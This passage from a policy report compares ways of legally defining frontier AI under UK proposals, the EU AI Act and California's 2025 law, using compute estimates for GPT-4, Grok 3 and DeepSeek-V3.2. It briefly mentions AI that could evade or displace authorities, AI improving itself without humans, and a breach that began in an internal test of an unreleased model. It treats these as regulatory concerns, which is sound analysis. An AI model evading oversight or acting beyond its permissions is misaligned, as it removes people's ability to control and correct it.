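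Burnham's warnings went further than his plans for legislation. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, the MPs who chair Commons committees, that humans must always remain in control of AI. 10 Downing Street's official account, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, sets out four "guardrails" for international agreement. One would have developers be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and another would let independent experts check how developers manage those risks. A frontier AI law might contain similar duties, but Burnham presented them as aims for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The only bill the account names is the cyber security one.

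Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law. An international standard would have advantages for a country where few of the leading developers are based, but waiting for one means that Labour's 2024 promise now depends partly on other governments. By early December 2026 ministers had introduced no frontier AI bill, and there was no sign of a consultation on one.

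In September 2026 the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel proposed a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban "artificial superintelligence". The bill defines this as AI able to seriously damage British security because it can disable, evade or displace the authorities. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* noted that the bill was due for its second reading on 13 November but was unlikely to get much further without government support.

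Ministers used a mixture of terms at the end of 2026. Narayan addressed "the companies developing the world's most powerful AI systems", according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026), which is close to the manifesto's language. He also used "frontier AI" for the tools the government would use to find weaknesses in its own computers. Burnham spoke of "frontier AI models" and of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. Because the latter term describes a process, ministers could use it to justify rules about how companies use AI in research, regardless of how capable the model is compared with others. Neither minister defined "frontier" in these statements or used "highly capable general-purpose AI", the term officials had chosen for regulation in 2024.

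### Ways to write a legal test

A law needs a test that a company can apply to itself. Legislators have mainly considered four kinds, which they can combine.

| Test | Can a developer apply it before training? | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | It misses a strong model trained efficiently |
| Measured capability | Only as a forecast | Testers disagree about which tests to use and what score is too high |
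| Company size | Usually | It misses a dangerous model from a small company |
| A list kept by a regulator | Only if the regulator rules in advance | The list may lag behind new models |

Measured capability comes closest to what worries governments, but Sobel's bill shows how difficult it is to define in law. A test of whether AI can "neutralise" the authorities gives developers no score to stay below, and the clearest evidence that a system had met it would be a disaster. A narrower test, such as whether a model helps untrained people complete a laboratory procedure, would be easier to apply, but Parliament would need a separate test for each danger it had in mind.

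Company size has little to do with what a model can do, but rules can use it because large firms can afford lawyers and safety teams, and few small ones can pay to train a leading model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes an American bill that combines size with cost. The bill covers a system if the computing to train it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

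Under that description, a new system would be exempt in the year of its release, when people understand it least. The bill also applies only to systems that a company offers to others. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model, so the bill may not cover the incident that prompted it.

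A size test also requires a definition of AI. Another American proposal would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to ask Congress for the right to operate, while smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out, the proposal does not define "AI company". It is unclear, for example, whether a supermarket that trains its own forecasting software would count.

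Once a company's model is on a regulator's list, the company has more certainty than under the other approaches. The regulator can weigh several kinds of evidence and correct mistakes without a new Act. But it needs the power to demand information, and a company with a lot to lose will challenge its decisions. If the list had to follow the 2023 definition, it would also need frequent revision, since new models have often overtaken the top one within a few weeks.

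### GPT-4 and Grok 3 under two laws

The EU's AI Act combines a compute threshold with a list of models. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, but can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its test results and number of users, and it publishes a list of models with systemic risk. Developers must test these models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

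California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets duties according to both compute and company size. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Anyone who trains one must publish certain information when they release it and report critical safety incidents. Heavier duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

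Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train GPT-4 and that xAI used about 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> for Grok 3, which it released in 2025. The table applies the two compute thresholds to these models and to DeepSeek-V3.2, ignoring when the laws took effect.

| Model | Estimated training compute | EU line (10<sup>25</sup> FLOP) | California line (10<sup>26</sup> FLOP) |
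|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Above: twice the line | Below: a fifth of the line |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Above: 46 times the line | Above: 4.6 times the line |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Below: 42 per cent of the line | Below: about 4 per cent of the line |

GPT-4 was the clearest case of frontier AI in Britain in 2023, but it is not a "frontier model" under California's law because its training compute was below the law's threshold. OpenAI's revenue is many times the Californian limit, but the revenue test matters only for companies that have trained a model above the compute threshold, so OpenAI would come under the law through a larger model. GPT-4's classification in the EU is also less certain than the table suggests, because OpenAI has not published the model's training compute. If the true figure were half of Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4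 would be right at the EU threshold.

Grok 3 exceeds both thresholds, so xAI has duties in both places. xAI also meets the $500 million annual revenue test, because its affiliates include the social network X, which earns far more than that. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trained an identical model would still have to report critical safety incidents in California, but it would not have to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. Its model would be just as dangerous, and it might have fewer people to oversee it. California's legislators accepted this to spare small companies the cost of the framework.

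DeepSeek-V3.2 scores nearly 21 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, although its developer used about a fifth as much compute as OpenAI did. The EU's compute test covers GPT-4 but not DeepSeek-V3.2, and California's covers neither.

This will happen more often as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving each year, a developer could match Grok 3 with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP about 2.2 years after its release. After about five and a half years, a developer could match it with less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is below the European threshold.

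The two laws provide different remedies. The European Commission can designate an efficient model individually, and can change the threshold without new legislation. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them. The Commission can therefore act faster, if it has enough staff to identify the models it is missing.

One advantage of fixed compute thresholds over the British definition is that they continue to cover a model after better ones appear. Grok 3, for example, will always be above both thresholds. Suppose a company releases a leading model in January, rivals overtake it in June, and criminals use it to attack a hospital in August. The company would still have to report the incident under a compute test, but its duty to report might have ended in June under a law that covered only models matching the best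 of the day.

### Who would stay outside a British law

If Parliament wrote the 2023 definition into an Act, and "today" meant the current date, developers could fall outside the Act by not improving their models while competitors improved theirs. The largest group outside it would probably be developers whose models are a few months behind the most advanced ones. If officials allowed only a narrow margin behind those models, they would exempt Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, for example, despite its results on AISI's cyber tests. The Act would then not require Z.ai to test the model before publishing its weights, which the company could never recall. A wider margin would cover Z.ai, but also many companies whose models pose less risk.

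Developers of narrow AI would also fall outside the rules, including those making protein-design tools or generators of fake intimate images. A law can deal with dangerous biological models separately. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set the reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations for most models but at 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In February 2024, British officials kept open the option of adding duties for narrow systems, but they have not used it.

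The software company that fine-tunes an older model to sort job applications would have no new duties, and neither would the retailer that uses the tool, though existing equality and data protection law would still apply to both. Officials intended this, with the new rules filling a gap left by existing law. The developer of the older model would be able to fix the fault but would face little legal pressure to do so, which is the situation the government criticised in its account of Ms Smith's case.

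Most of the companies covered by the definition would be foreign. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are American. An Act could make compliance a condition of offering a model to British customers, but this might not cover a model that a company used only in its own laboratory in California. In its response of February 2024, the UK government said only that it would "continue to assess" whether the rules needed to apply abroad.
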